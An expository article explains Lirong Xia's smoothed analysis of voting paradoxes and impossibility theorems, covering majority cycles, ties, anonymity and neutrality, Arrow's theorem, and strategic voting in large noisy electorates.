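# Lirong Xia's smoothed analysis of voting paradoxes and impossibility theorems

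## Voting paradoxes and the model of noisy voters

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn the preferences of many people into one group decision. In voting, the standard case, each voter ranks the alternatives, and a voting rule uses the full collection of rankings, called a profile, to pick a winner. The field's best-known results are negative. One majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, and some modest requirements for a voting rule are incompatible. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), Lirong Xia, a computer scientist at Rutgers University (until 2024 at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute), investigated how often these failures happen.

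Xia started from the way theorists prove such results. To show that no rule can meet some set of demands, they need only one profile on which every rule fails, and that profile may be very odd. Xia granted that the worst case may be the right one to study for political elections, which are rare and have high stakes. He doubted that it suits the small decisions that groups make all the time with software that learns what their members want. Shah's *Optimal Social Decision Making* gives the example of friends choosing a restaurant. Xia has built software of this kind himself. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists OPRA, an open-source online system for collecting and combining preferences.

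A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, did not accept its motivation. The reviewer argued that an impossibility theorem applies to every system, so even a very clever one will sometimes have to do something stupid. That is correct, and Xia's theorems don't contradict it. Xia wanted to know how likely such failures are.

### Three impossibility results

The oldest of the results goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks a over b over c, a second ranks b over c over a, and a third ranks c over a over b. The first and third voters prefer a to b, the first and second prefer b to c, and the second and third prefer c to a. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so whichever alternative wins, a majority would have preferred a different one. The same cycle can occur with many voters. If 3,000 people are split equally among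 the three rankings, each majority is 2,000 to 1,000, and any 499 people could change their ballots in any way without breaking the cycle.

Anonymity means that it makes no difference who cast which ballot. Neutrality means that the rule has no built-in favourite, so renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames the winner in the same way. Resolvability means that the rule always selects exactly one winner. The ANR impossibility is the theorem that no rule can always have all three properties. Two voters are enough to prove it. Suppose a rule has all three properties, and one voter ranks a over b while the other ranks b over a. The rule must select a winner, say a. Swapping the names a and b on both ballots makes b the winner, by neutrality. But there is still one ballot of each kind, with only the voters exchanged, so by anonymity the winner is still a, a contradiction. Unlike the cycle,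 this example is fragile, because it needs an exact tie, which one more voter would break.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that produce a full group ranking, not just a winner. With three or more alternatives, no such rule can meet all four conditions that Sen (2008) names in *Social choice*. The rule must work for every possible profile (unrestricted domain). It must rank x above y whenever every voter does (the Pareto principle). It must rank x against y using only the voters' rankings of those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). And it must not simply copy one voter (non-dictatorship). Pairwise majority, which compares the alternatives two at a time by majority vote, meets the last three conditions, but it can produce cycles instead of a ranking. If cycles never arose, pairwise majority would avoid Arrow's impossibility result, and Xia relies on this link between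 cycles and the theorem.

According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Amartya Sen's 1998 award in economics, Arrow's theorem long seemed an insurmountable obstacle to normative economics, the study of which social outcomes are better. Xia's title, *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, adds the word "smoothed" to the title of Sen's prize lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1998).

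### Two older ways out

Most earlier attempts to get round the impossibilities either restricted what voters may think or assumed a probability distribution over it.

The classic restriction is to single-peaked preferences. The alternatives lie on a line, such as left to right in politics, and each voter has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. If everybody's ranking fits the same line, majority cycles cannot occur. The three-voter example does not fit because each alternative is somebody's last choice, whereas the middle one of three alternatives on a line is never anybody's last choice. According to Econlib, Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik specified further conditions that eliminate cycles. But nobody can make real voters satisfy such conditions, and Xia called the approach "restrictive" in his conference slides.

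The probabilistic approach usually assumes impartial culture, in which every voter independently draws a ranking uniformly at random. With three alternatives, each of the six possible rankings has probability one sixth. This makes the calculations manageable, but it describes an electorate with no leanings, where either alternative is equally likely to win a head-to-head contest. Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rothe (2020), in *Towards Reality*, noted that impartial culture is easy to distinguish from real voting data. A more realistic distribution would also be open to dispute because, as Xia observed, researchers have not agreed on one.

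### Smoothed analysis, from algorithms to elections

Computer scientists had met the same dilemma when they tried to explain why certain algorithms run fast. The main example was the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947 for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The constraints define a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the quantity at each step. It is fast in practice, but researchers had constructed inputs on which common versions take exponentially many steps. Others had proved that it is fast on average over random inputs, but this explained little because real problems do not look random.

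Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two measures. Let T(x) be the running time on input x. Worst-case analysis takes the maximum of T(x) over all inputs, and average-case analysis takes its mean over random ones. Spielman and Teng took

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_r\big[\,T(x+\sigma\lVert x\rVert r)\,\big],$$

where r is random (Gaussian) noise and σ sets its size relative to the input. An adversary picks the worst input x, nature then shakes it slightly, and the analyst averages over the shaking. As σ goes to zero this becomes the worst case, and when σ is so large that the noise swamps the input it becomes the average case. They proved that, for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time grows only polynomially in the size of the problem and in 1/σ. Bad inputs exist, but they are isolated, and since real data carry measurement error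 anyway, a user would have to be unlucky to land on one. In a short survey under the same title, Spielman and Teng explained the name with a picture: plot running time as a landscape over the inputs, blur it a little, and the smoothed complexity is the highest peak left.

Xia put a profile in the place of the input, and in the place of running time a yes-or-no question: does the failure occur at this profile? His model runs as follows. Fix the number of alternatives m, and fix a set Π of permitted probability distributions over the m! possible rankings. The adversary assigns each voter j a distribution π<sub>j</sub> from Π, with full freedom to give different voters different ones. Each voter then draws a ranking from his or her own distribution, independently of the rest. The smoothed likelihood of a failure is the highest probability that the adversary can bring about:

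$$\sup_{(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\in\Pi^n}\;\Pr_{P\sim(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)}\big(\text{the failure occurs at } P\big).$$

For a desirable property, such as avoiding a cycle, Xia instead takes the lowest probability, which equals one minus the highest probability of getting a cycle. He then holds m and Π fixed and asks what happens as the number of voters n grows. His later papers call the same model "semi-random".

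The Mallows model is one way to specify Π. Each voter has a central ranking and casts a ranking with probability proportional to φ<sup>k</sup>, where k is the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings order differently and φ lies between 0 (no noise) and 1 (uniform). With three alternatives and φ = 0.5, a voter casts the central ranking about 38% of the time and its exact reverse about 5% of the time. The adversary chooses the central rankings, and φ too if Π allows a range of values.

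The theorems need three assumptions. First, Π must be closed, a technical condition meaning that any distribution the adversary can approximate arbitrarily closely is itself in Π. Second, the noise must be strictly positive, meaning that for some fixed ε > 0, every voter casts every possible ranking with probability at least ε, however large n gets. Third, voters' rankings must be drawn independently.

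The model requires only the noise to be independent across voters. Their underlying preferences may be correlated in any way, because the adversary can give a whole town the same distribution or set one half of the electorate against the other. Xia defended the independence assumption as standard in psychology and economics, where models such as logistic regression also add independent errors to arbitrary underlying values. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted the assumption for voters on a social network, and the doubt seems fair. If a rumour pushes a thousand people off their usual rankings in the same direction on the same day, their noise is correlated, and the model can't represent this unless the rumour is counted as part of the adversary's choice.

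Another reviewer objected to the name "smoothed analysis". In Spielman and Teng's work, the adversary picks an input, which is then randomly perturbed. Xia's adversary instead picks distributions from a family Π, as earlier work on voting had done with narrower families. The reviewer agreed that Xia's version is strictly more general, since adding reasonable noise to a fixed profile is a special case of it. The objection is more about credit than substance, but it does show how much the model depends on which distributions Π contains.

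Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rothe independently had the same idea in the same year. They were mainly interested in how hard it is to compute a successful manipulation or bribery of an election, and they proposed perturbing each vote of a given profile with Mallows noise. They remarked that the approach could also show how much voting paradoxes and ties matter in practice, but proved no theorems. Xia and Zheng soon followed up the computational side in *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (2020).

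### How fast a failure fades

Whether a profile contains a tie or a cycle depends only on how many voters cast each ranking. With three alternatives that makes six counts, and a cycle from a to b to c and back amounts to three linear inequalities on them. The first is

$$x_{abc}+x_{acb}+x_{cab} \;>\; x_{bac}+x_{bca}+x_{cba},$$

or in words, more voters put a above b than the reverse. Xia's main technical lemma covers any event of this linear kind. He first proved it with bounds that are tight for infinitely many n, and in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) he sharpened it to hold for every n.

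Let q be the number of possible votes (m! if voters rank m alternatives), and let the event be the set H of count vectors x that satisfy Ax ≤ b, where A is a matrix of integers. Let H<sub>0</sub> be the relaxed set Ax ≤ 0, and d its dimension. The relaxation drops constants such as "by at least one vote", which stop mattering when n is large. Finally, let CH(Π) be the set of all weighted averages of permitted distributions. Then the adversary's best probability is

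$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if no profile of } n \text{ votes satisfies the constraints,}\\[2pt] \exp(-\Theta(n)) & \text{if some profile does, but no point of } CH(\Pi) \text{ lies in } H_0,\\[2pt] \Theta\big(n^{-(q-d)/2}\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where Θ means "of this order, up to constant factors".

The reasoning behind the three cases is simpler than the proof. The expected counts are the sum of the distributions the adversary has chosen, and the actual counts usually fall within roughly √n of them. If no average of permitted distributions satisfies the relaxed constraints, the expected counts are at a distance proportional to n from any profile that shows the event, and a deviation that large is exponentially unlikely. If some average does satisfy them, the adversary can place the expected counts at or near the event, but the actual counts must still hit it exactly. The number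 q − d counts the independent equations among the constraints. Each equation requires a quantity spread over about √n values to take a single one of them, which multiplies the probability by about 1/√n. If there are no equations, the probability can stay constant. Xia's main difficulty was proving the exact power, because the standard central limit theorems have errors of order 1/√n, larger than many of the probabilities he wanted to measure.

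A two-way tie is a good test of the lemma because binomial arithmetic can check the answer. There are two alternatives, so q = 2, and a tie is the single equation x<sub>a</sub> = x<sub>b</sub>, which defines a line, so d = 1. A tie is impossible with an odd number of voters. With an even number, suppose first that everyone tosses a fair coin, so that Π holds only the distribution (1/2, 1/2). That distribution satisfies the equation, so the lemma gives a probability of order n<sup>−1/2</sup>. The true chance of a tie falls from about 8% at n = 100 to 2.5% at n = 1,000, a little under a third as high.

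Now suppose that every voter leans two to one towards a. The only permitted distribution is (2/3, 1/3), which does not satisfy the equation, and the probability of a tie is the fair-coin probability multiplied by (8/9)<sup>n/2</sup>. This is about 0.02% at n = 100 and below 10<sup>−26</sup> at n = 1,000.

The adversary does better if Π contains both leanings, two to one for a and two to one for b. No voter is then equally likely to favour a or b, but the adversary can assign each distribution to half the voters. The average is again (1/2, 1/2), and the chance of a tie is back to about 8.5% at n = 100 and 2.7% at n = 1,000, so a polarised electorate is about as likely to tie as an indifferent one. This is why the lemma is stated in terms of averages of permitted distributions rather than individual distributions.

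Without noise, the adversary would order half the voters to each side and get a tie every time. The amount of noise also matters a great deal in electorates of realistic size. If each voter departs from orders only 1% of the time, the adversary gets a tie about 47% of the time at n = 100 and still 13% of the time at n = 1,000. The rate is n<sup>−1/2</sup> as before, but the constant is much bigger. Xia acknowledges as a limitation of the lemma that its constants depend on Π, q and the event, all of which he holds fixed. He thinks the limitation is mild, but for ten alternatives q is already above 3.6 million, and a theorem about what happens as n goes to infinity may be of little use to a group of fifty people.

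A tie requires an equation to hold, but the event that a gets more votes than b requires only a strict inequality. If each voter flips a fair coin, the probability of this event is exactly one half when n is odd and slightly less when n is large and even, because a tie is possible. It does not approach zero as n grows. A Condorcet cycle also involves only strict inequalities, so whenever the permitted distributions can average out to a cycle, a larger electorate does not protect against one.

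## Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem in large electorates

Whether noise protects a large electorate from Condorcet cycles depends on which averages the adversary can form. Call a loop of three or more alternatives a weak cycle if each alternative at least ties with the next one. An ordinary Condorcet cycle is a weak cycle, and so is a three-way tie. In 2020 Xia proved that if Π is closed and the noise is strictly positive, the adversary's best probability of producing a Condorcet cycle is

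$$\begin{cases}\exp(-\Omega(n)) & \text{if no distribution in } CH(\Pi) \text{ has a weak cycle,}\\[2pt] \Omega(1)\ \text{for infinitely many } n & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where exp(−Ω(n)) means "at most exponentially small" and Ω(1) means "at least some positive constant". The chance of a tie can fade slowly, at a rate like n<sup>−1/2</sup>, but cycles have no such middle ground.

The proof applies Xia's lemma to one majority pattern at a time. A pattern records the winner of each head-to-head contest, or a tie, and the number of patterns depends only on m. If no permitted average has a weak cycle, each pattern that contains a cycle is exponentially unlikely. Their total probability is also exponentially small, because the number of patterns is fixed. If some permitted average has a weak cycle, Xia breaks its ties in the direction that completes the cycle. The resulting pattern can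 consist entirely of strict majorities, so it imposes no equations and its probability need not shrink. The restriction to infinitely many n comes from the first version of the lemma.

### What survives the noise

In an example with 300 voters, 100 start with each of the rankings a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b. Each voter keeps their ranking with probability 0.6 and otherwise casts one of the six possible rankings at random. Without noise, each of the three majorities is 200 to 100, a margin of 100 votes. Random ballots add nothing to a margin on average, so with noise it averages 60. Its variance is 300 × (1 − 0.6²) = 192, so its standard deviation is about 14. The cycle breaks only if some margin falls more than four standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of less than one in 10,000. The cycle is less secure in a smaller electorate, and with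 30 voters it would survive only a little over 60% of the time.

Mallows noise with φ = 0.5 scrambles the same cycle more thoroughly, leaving an average margin of n/21 in each pairwise contest. With 300 voters, that is about 14 votes, less than one standard deviation. But with 30,000 voters it is about 1,430 votes, or nine standard deviations, and the cycle is again almost certain to survive.

If all 300 voters instead share the same underlying ranking, a over b over c, and the noise is the milder kind again, the margins of a over b, b over c and a over c all average 180 votes. A cycle could arise only if at least one of these margins reversed, which would require it to fall 13 standard deviations below its average. In an electorate of 30,000, cycles would almost never occur even if voters kept the shared ranking just 5% of the time. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that Caragiannis and colleagues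 had already proved a result of this kind for the Mallows model, so the reassuring half of Xia's theorem was in effect known.

In both electorates the noise averages out, so the majorities in the votes match those in the underlying preferences, including any cycles.

### How far the optimism reaches

The reassuring half is also narrower than it looks. Suppose that Π is symmetric between the alternatives, so that for each distribution it contains, it also contains every copy with the alternatives relabelled. Take any distribution π in Π and average it over all m! relabellings. For a given ranking R, the average is

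$$\frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\sigma}\pi(\sigma(R))=\frac{1}{m!},$$

because σ(R) runs through every ranking exactly once and the probabilities add up to one. So the uniform distribution is always among the permitted averages. Under it every pair of alternatives ties, and with three or more alternatives that makes a weak cycle. For every symmetric Π, then, the adversary can keep the chance of a cycle above a constant. Both of the example models in Xia's paper are symmetric. One is the Mallows model with a range of φ. The other is the Plackett–Luce model, in which each alternative has a weight and a voter fills the ranking from the top, picking among the remaining alternatives with probability proportional to weight.

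When every voter actually draws from the uniform distribution, which is impartial culture, the constant is modest. With three alternatives and three voters, 12 of the 216 possible profiles contain a cycle, or 5.6%. In a large electorate the three margins behave like normal variables with pairwise correlation −1/3, and the probability of a cycle approaches

$$\frac14-\frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13\approx 8.8\%.$$

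An adversary who can assign different rankings to different voters can make a majority cycle far more likely than this. With three alternatives and Mallows noise at any φ below 1, if the adversary splits the voters equally among the three rankings that form a cycle, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one as n grows.

In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Xia concluded that the paradox and the ANR impossibility "may not be a big concern in practice". The introduction adds "in some natural settings", and for cycles the conclusion depends almost entirely on this qualification. An analyst who wants the adversary to be free to choose the voters' preferences will naturally use a symmetric Π, and then cycles persist. To make cycles unlikely in large electorates, the analyst has to rule out some averages in advance, which requires some knowledge of which alternatives people prefer. This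 restricts preferences, an approach that Xia had found too restrictive, but it is milder than single-peakedness because individual voters may still cast any ranking and only the expected majorities must not form a cycle.

The reviewers disagreed about this. One wrote that for Condorcet's theorem "things look the same" after smoothing, and could not see the point. Another thought the paper explained why many practitioners had never worried much about cycles. The first reviewer seems closer to the truth, though "the same" is a bit strong, since the theorem does show in which electorates cycles become unlikely. Justifying the practitioners' lack of worry would also take evidence, which no theorem can supply, that real electorates are more like the 300 voters with a shared ranking than like the 300 in a cycle.

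### Cycles in real ballots

For political elections in the United States, that seems to be true. In the data of *BallotRank* (2026), all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections had a Condorcet winner. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes an exception and identifies only one earlier documented case, a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis. The share of elections without a Condorcet winner is a little higher in the larger, mostly multi-winner collection behind *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023), at 13 of 1,171, or about 1.1%. Both rates are well below the 8.8% that impartial culture gives for three alternatives, a figure that would be higher with more alternatives.

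*BallotRank* also covers 22,309 small online polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked voting. Only 73.62% of them had a Condorcet winner, whereas almost all the political elections in the data did. The polls with a Condorcet winner had on average nine alternatives and 33 ballots. Some of the others may have had a tie at the top rather than a cycle, since exact ties are common in small groups. Still, the result is awkward for Xia, who had small everyday decisions in mind rather than political elections.

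Xia asked whether a profile contains any cycle, so none of these counts exactly measures cycles in his sense. An election can have a Condorcet winner and still have a cycle among the losers.

### Electing the Condorcet winner

Even when there is a Condorcet winner, the voting rule may not choose it. Suppose that 400 voters rank a over b over c, 350 rank c over b over a, and 250 rank b over c over a. Alternative b beats a by 600 to 400 and beats c by 650 to 350. Plurality, which counts only first places, elects a, although 600 of the 1,000 voters rank a last. With the noise from the earlier example, b is still very unlikely to win under plurality. On average b beats a by 120 votes but has 90 fewer first places than a, and both gaps are more than four standard deviations.

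Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, studied how often rules fail in this way. He gave the adversary the task of minimising the probability that a rule meets the Condorcet criterion, for rules that award points by position and for rules that eliminate alternatives round by round. The minimum depends on the rule and on the permitted averages:

- It is exactly 1 for some elimination rules, such as Baldwin's, which drops the alternative with the lowest Borda score in each round and can never drop a Condorcet winner.
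- It is 1 − exp(−Θ(n)) if every permitted average meets the criterion with room to spare.
- It is exp(−Θ(n)) if some average has a Condorcet winner that the rule passes over, as in the example. In a large electorate the adversary can then make the rule fail almost every time.
- It can stay strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for plurality under impartial culture.

The minimum can also be of order n<sup>−1/2</sup>, but only for even n. This can happen when two alternatives tie with each other in some average, beat all the rest, and both lose under the rule. After the noise is added, one of the two usually beats the other and becomes a Condorcet winner that the rule does not elect. The rule satisfies the criterion only if the two tie exactly, because then there is no Condorcet winner and the criterion holds by default.

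Plurality, Borda and veto, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places, always satisfy participation. For single transferable vote and the other standard rules that Xia studied, the worst-case probability of satisfying it is 1 − Θ(n<sup>−1/2</sup>) when there are at least four alternatives and the permitted averages include the uniform distribution. Violations are rare because one abstention can change the result only near a tie. Hervé Moulin had proved that with four or more alternatives no rule can always satisfy both participation and the Condorcet criterion, and Xia concluded that the Condorcet criterion is the bigger worry.

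He also ran the rules on 315 election profiles from Preflib, a public library of preference data, and checked both requirements on each.

| Rule | How it chooses | Condorcet criterion met | Participation met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 96.8% | 100% |
| Borda | Most Borda points | 92.4% | 100% |
| Veto | Fewest last places | 74.2% | 100% |
| Single transferable vote | Drops the alternative with the fewest first places, round by round | 99.7% | 99.7% |
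| Black's rule | The Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner | 100% | 99.4% |

Four further rules, all of which always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, met participation at least 99.7% of the time.

The ordering agrees with the theory, but with only 315 profiles, a score of 99.7% means one failure and 99.4% means two. A profile without a Condorcet winner counts as a success, so the 100% for Black's rule does not show how common cycles are. Xia explained that Veto's poor score is largely an artefact of profiles with more alternatives than voters, where many alternatives have no last places and the Condorcet winner loses on the tie-break. The test also used only complete rankings, while voters in many real elections list just a few candidates.

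A smoothed likelihood is the worst that an adversary can do with a given Π, while each real profile is one draw from one electorate. The Preflib figures can show that failures are uncommon in the collection, but not that Xia's bounds are right or how a rule would fare in an electorate unlike those in the collection. There is some independent evidence that failures are uncommon in American elections. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that ranked-choice voting (the single-winner form of single transferable vote) almost always elected the Condorcet winner. Among elections without a majority candidate, roughly 0.5–1.1% had paradoxes in which voters would have done better to stay home.

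### Regions of failure

Xia derived his rates one requirement at a time. In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) looked for what the failures that persist despite noise have in common. In their slightly narrower model, the adversary fixes a starting profile, and the same kind of noise then perturbs each ballot independently.

Think of a profile as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters casting each ranking. Suppose that around some profile there is a ball of radius r in which the rule fails at every point. Flanigan and colleagues proved that, if the noise is small enough, the rule still fails after the noise with probability at least

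$$1-\exp(-r^2 n/2),$$

where n is the number of voters and the adversary scales up the electorate by copying the starting profile. The argument is short. Independent noise moves the shares of a large profile only slightly and in a predictable way, so the noisy profile stays inside the ball.

The 300-voter cycle lies in a ball of this kind, since any 49 voters could change their ballots without breaking it. The example also shows that the condition on the noise is stricter than necessary. The noise changes about 100 ballots, twice as many as the worst-case guarantee covers, but the cycle remains because random changes mostly cancel out. Flanigan and colleagues likewise proved that existing cycles persist with high probability.

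They then examined four requirements: the Condorcet criterion, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the election of any alternative that a majority ranks first, and consistency (if separate parts of the electorate would all elect b, the whole electorate must elect b too). For plurality, the other position-based rules and three well-known rules built on head-to-head contests, they found that any violation of these requirements persists under noise.

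All of the rules violate independence. For a rule that picks a winner, independence means that if a wins, c cannot become the winner unless some voter changes their order of a and c. In the 1,000-voter example, if the 250 supporters of b move c above b, nobody's order of a and c changes, but c now has 600 first places and wins. The same violation occurs at nearby profiles, so noise does not remove it. Participation, by contrast, fails only close to the boundaries where the winner changes. These boundaries have no interior, so noise can move a profile away from them.

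Flanigan and colleagues suspect that this happens because the rules are simple. A rule that people can understand tends to treat similar profiles similarly, so if it fails on one profile, it probably fails on similar ones too. If they are right, a designer who wanted only isolated failures might have to accept a rule that few voters could understand.

### Arrow's theorem

One NeurIPS reviewer thought the main weakness of Xia's 2020 paper was that it did not deal with Arrow's theorem, "the big one". Xia had covered it only in part. Where majority cycles become rare as the electorate grows, pairwise majority almost always avoids Arrow's impossibility. With a symmetric Π, cycles remain, so pairwise majority no longer avoids it. Since all the familiar rules still violate independence of irrelevant alternatives under noise, one might expect Arrow's theorem to hold under noise as well.

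Formally, Arrow's theorem does not survive smoothed analysis. Flanigan and colleagues used a version of the theorem for rules that pick a winner from at least three alternatives. No such rule can satisfy independence, unanimity (if everyone ranks an alternative first, it wins) and non-dictatorship (no voter's first choice always wins). They get around this with a rule that elects voter 1's favourite on every profile except one, chosen arbitrarily, where somebody else wins, so voter 1 is not strictly a dictator.

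Unanimity can fail only at the exceptional profile, which strictly positive noise makes exponentially unlikely. Independence can also fail at other profiles, because changing some ballots might turn them into the exceptional one. But such a change can preserve every voter's ordering of a particular pair of alternatives only if all voters already order that pair as in the exceptional profile. With independent noise in the ballots of n voters, that is exponentially unlikely too. So the rule always satisfies non-dictatorship, and it satisfies unanimity and independence with probability approaching one.

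This rule is not a real solution, since voter 1 decides practically every election, and Flanigan and colleagues did not call it one. It counts as non-dictatorial because Arrow's definition requires only a single exception to dictatorship among all possible profiles. That requirement is harmless in the original theorem, where the other conditions must hold on every profile. Once those conditions may fail on rare profiles, a rule can satisfy the definition by departing from dictatorship on just one of them.

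They therefore proposed a stricter condition, local non-dictatorship. It holds at a profile if each voter, with everyone else's ballot fixed, could cast some ballot whose first choice would not win. The near-dictatorship fails this condition at almost every profile, because whichever alternative voter 1 switches to ranking first will win. Arrow's theorem still implies that no rule can satisfy independence, unanimity and local non-dictatorship on every profile. They left open whether some rule can satisfy all three with probability approaching one, whatever the starting profile, and nobody appears to have published an answer since.

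## Ties, equal treatment and strategic voting in large electorates

Cycles persist under noise because they occur throughout whole regions of profiles. Ties occur in far fewer profiles, and a single voter can change the winner only when the profile is within a vote or two of a tie. Noise spreads the counts over a range of about √n votes, so even an adversary trying to produce a tie or near-tie succeeds with a probability of only about 1/√n.

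Flanigan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under all the standard voting rules, a finite number of flat boundaries separate profiles with different winners. If a group of voters grows more slowly than √n, the chance that it could change the result approaches zero, whether its members lie, abstain or change their votes in any other way.

### How often elections tie

Marchant asked in 2001 how likely ties are under impartial culture, and the question remained open for most voting rules. Xia answered much of it in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* For single transferable vote and for rules that award points by position, the probability that exactly k alternatives tie for first place is of order n<sup>−(k−1)/2</sup>, provided that n votes can produce such a tie. The exponent follows from his lemma, since a tie among k alternatives requires k − 1 equations to hold.

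Under plurality with three alternatives, a tie for first place occurs about 4% of the time with 300 voters and 0.4% of the time with 30,000. A three-way tie occurs about 0.3% and 0.003% of the time, respectively. Xia mentions an Alabama law that settles ties between "the two highest candidates" for county offices by lot but has no provision for three-way ties. At these rates, the omission should rarely matter in a large county.

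Copeland's rule is the exception. It gives an alternative one point for each rival it beats head to head. In a Condorcet cycle among three alternatives, each beats exactly one other, so all three tie on one point. This requires only three strict majorities, not an exact equation among the vote counts. Under impartial culture, the chance of such a tie therefore approaches 8.8%, the chance of a cycle, rather than zero as the number of voters grows.

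The ordering is different in real data. In the Preflib collection, Xia found ties in 1.6% of profiles under Borda, 2.6% under Copeland and 31.3% under veto. Copeland produces fewer ties than impartial culture would suggest, presumably because cycles at the top are less common in these profiles. Veto's figure again comes from profiles with more alternatives than voters, where all the alternatives that no voter ranks last tie for first. The theorem about large n does not apply to these profiles.

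Xia cites the American presidential election of 1800 as evidence that ties happen even when the stakes are high. Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr tied in the electoral college, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them. But party discipline caused that tie. Each elector cast two votes, and all 73 Republican electors voted for both men, without the independent randomness that makes ties rare.

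### Breaking ties without favourites

A rule that must name one winner needs a way to break ties. It can use a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, which favours some alternatives, or follow the ballot of a designated voter, which favours that voter. With either method, unequal treatment is about as common as ties. Xia proved that under position-based rules, if the uniform distribution is among the permitted averages, the adversary can make the probability of violating equal treatment at least order n<sup>−1/2</sup> for infinitely many n.

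Most ties do not force anyone to play favourites, though. Suppose that 12 people vote as follows:

| Ranking | Votes |
|---|---|
| a over b over c | 4 |
| b over a over c | 4 |
| a over c over b | 1 |
| b over c over a | 1 |
| c over a over b | 2 |

Under plurality, a and b tie with five votes each, but their positions are not identical. If they swapped names, the last two ballots would read c over b over a, which would change the number of ballots with each ranking. A rule can use this difference to choose between a and b without depending on their names or on who cast which ballot.

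Equal treatment becomes impossible when the profile is too symmetrical. In Condorcet's example, three voters rank a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b. Renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a produces the same three ballots in a different order. Anonymity requires the winner to stay the same, but neutrality requires the winner to change according to the renaming, so no choice of winner satisfies both.

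Xia showed that the ANR impossibility arises only from profiles where, for each alternative, some relabelling moves that alternative and leaves all the vote counts unchanged. No rule can elect a single winner on such a profile while satisfying both anonymity and neutrality. On any other profile, at least one alternative is not moved by any relabelling that preserves the vote counts, and a rule can elect it while satisfying both. Xia built two rules that do this. On the profiles where satisfying both is impossible, one rule elects a predetermined alternative, which preserves anonymity, and the other elects voter 1's favourite, which preserves neutrality.

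The failure rate is then the probability of drawing one of these symmetrical profiles. With three alternatives, the six rankings fall into two sets of three, and the rankings within each set must have the same number of votes. This gives four equations, so the probability is of order n<sup>−2</sup>. Under impartial culture with 300 voters, the probability is about one in 100,000. It is zero whenever the number of voters is not a multiple of three.

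For the general formula, consider sets of relabellings that between them move every alternative, and that are closed in the sense that doing one after another gives a relabelling in the same set. Let ℓ be the size of the smallest such set that leaves some permitted average unchanged, counting the relabelling that changes nothing. The m! rankings then fall into groups of ℓ with equal counts. Each group contributes ℓ − 1 equations, which makes (1 − 1/ℓ)m! in all. Under either of Xia's two rules, the adversary's best probability of a violation is

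$$\begin{cases}O\big(n^{-(1-1/\ell)\,m!/2}\big) & \text{if such a set exists,}\\[2pt] \exp(-\Omega(n)) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where O means "at most of this order". No voting rule has a faster rate, since for infinitely many n the adversary can achieve a probability of the same kind against any rule. The exponential case applies, for instance, when all voters lean towards the same ranking. If the uniform distribution is a permitted average, ℓ depends only on the number of alternatives. It is 2 when m is even, because swapping the alternatives in pairs moves them all, and it is 3, 5 or 6 when m is odd. With four alternatives, the best possible rate is n<sup>−6</sup>.

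Xia warned that his two rules may be hard to compute. They can also achieve an optimal rate of equal treatment by electing an alternative that every voter ranks last. If one of two voters ranks a over b over c and the other ranks b over a over c, swapping a and b leaves the profile unchanged, so the only winner that treats everyone equally is c.

Xia's practical proposal avoids this because it only chooses among alternatives that are already tied. Among the rankings whose vote count no other ranking shares, it picks the one with the most votes and breaks the tie in that ranking's order. In the example of 12 voters above, two rankings have four votes each and two have one each, so none of these qualifies. The ranking c over a over b is the only one with two votes. It puts a above b, so a wins.

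This method is anonymous because it depends only on the counts, and neutral because relabelling the alternatives also relabels the decisive ranking. It lacks a decisive ranking only if every count occurs at least twice. This is most likely to happen when the m! rankings form pairs with equal counts, which takes m!/2 equations, so the failure rate is at most of order n<sup>−m!/4</sup>. For four alternatives that is n<sup>−6</sup>, and Xia proved that the method achieves the best possible rate whenever m is even. For three alternatives it is n<sup>−1.5</sup>, short of the optimal n<sup>−2</sup>. Part of the shortfall comes from profiles like that of the two voters above, where the method picks a or b and so violates equal treatment, which seems the lesser error.

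Xia's method fails far less often than a fixed order. With three alternatives and 300 voters under impartial culture, breaking plurality ties alphabetically fails about 4% of the time. Xia's method has no decisive ranking only about 0.2% of the time, and even then this matters only if there is a tie to break. The method is of little use, however, for small groups with many options. If 50 people rank ten alternatives and no two ballots are alike, every ranking has either one vote or none, so no count is unique and another tie-breaker is needed.

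### Strategic voting by groups

The classic Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that when at least three alternatives can win, a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences under any rule that is not a dictatorship. A rule is strategy-proof if this never happens. Xia (2023), in *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*, asked how rare such opportunities can be under a rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion.

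He let groups of up to B voters act together, where B is at most √n, and assumed that the uniform distribution is a permitted average. He proved that under every voting rule, the adversary can bring about a violation of the Condorcet criterion or of strategy-proofness with a probability of at least

$$c\,\frac{B}{\sqrt n},$$

where c does not depend on n, B or the rule, though it may vary exponentially with the number of alternatives. The same bound holds for the Condorcet criterion and participation when there are at least four alternatives.

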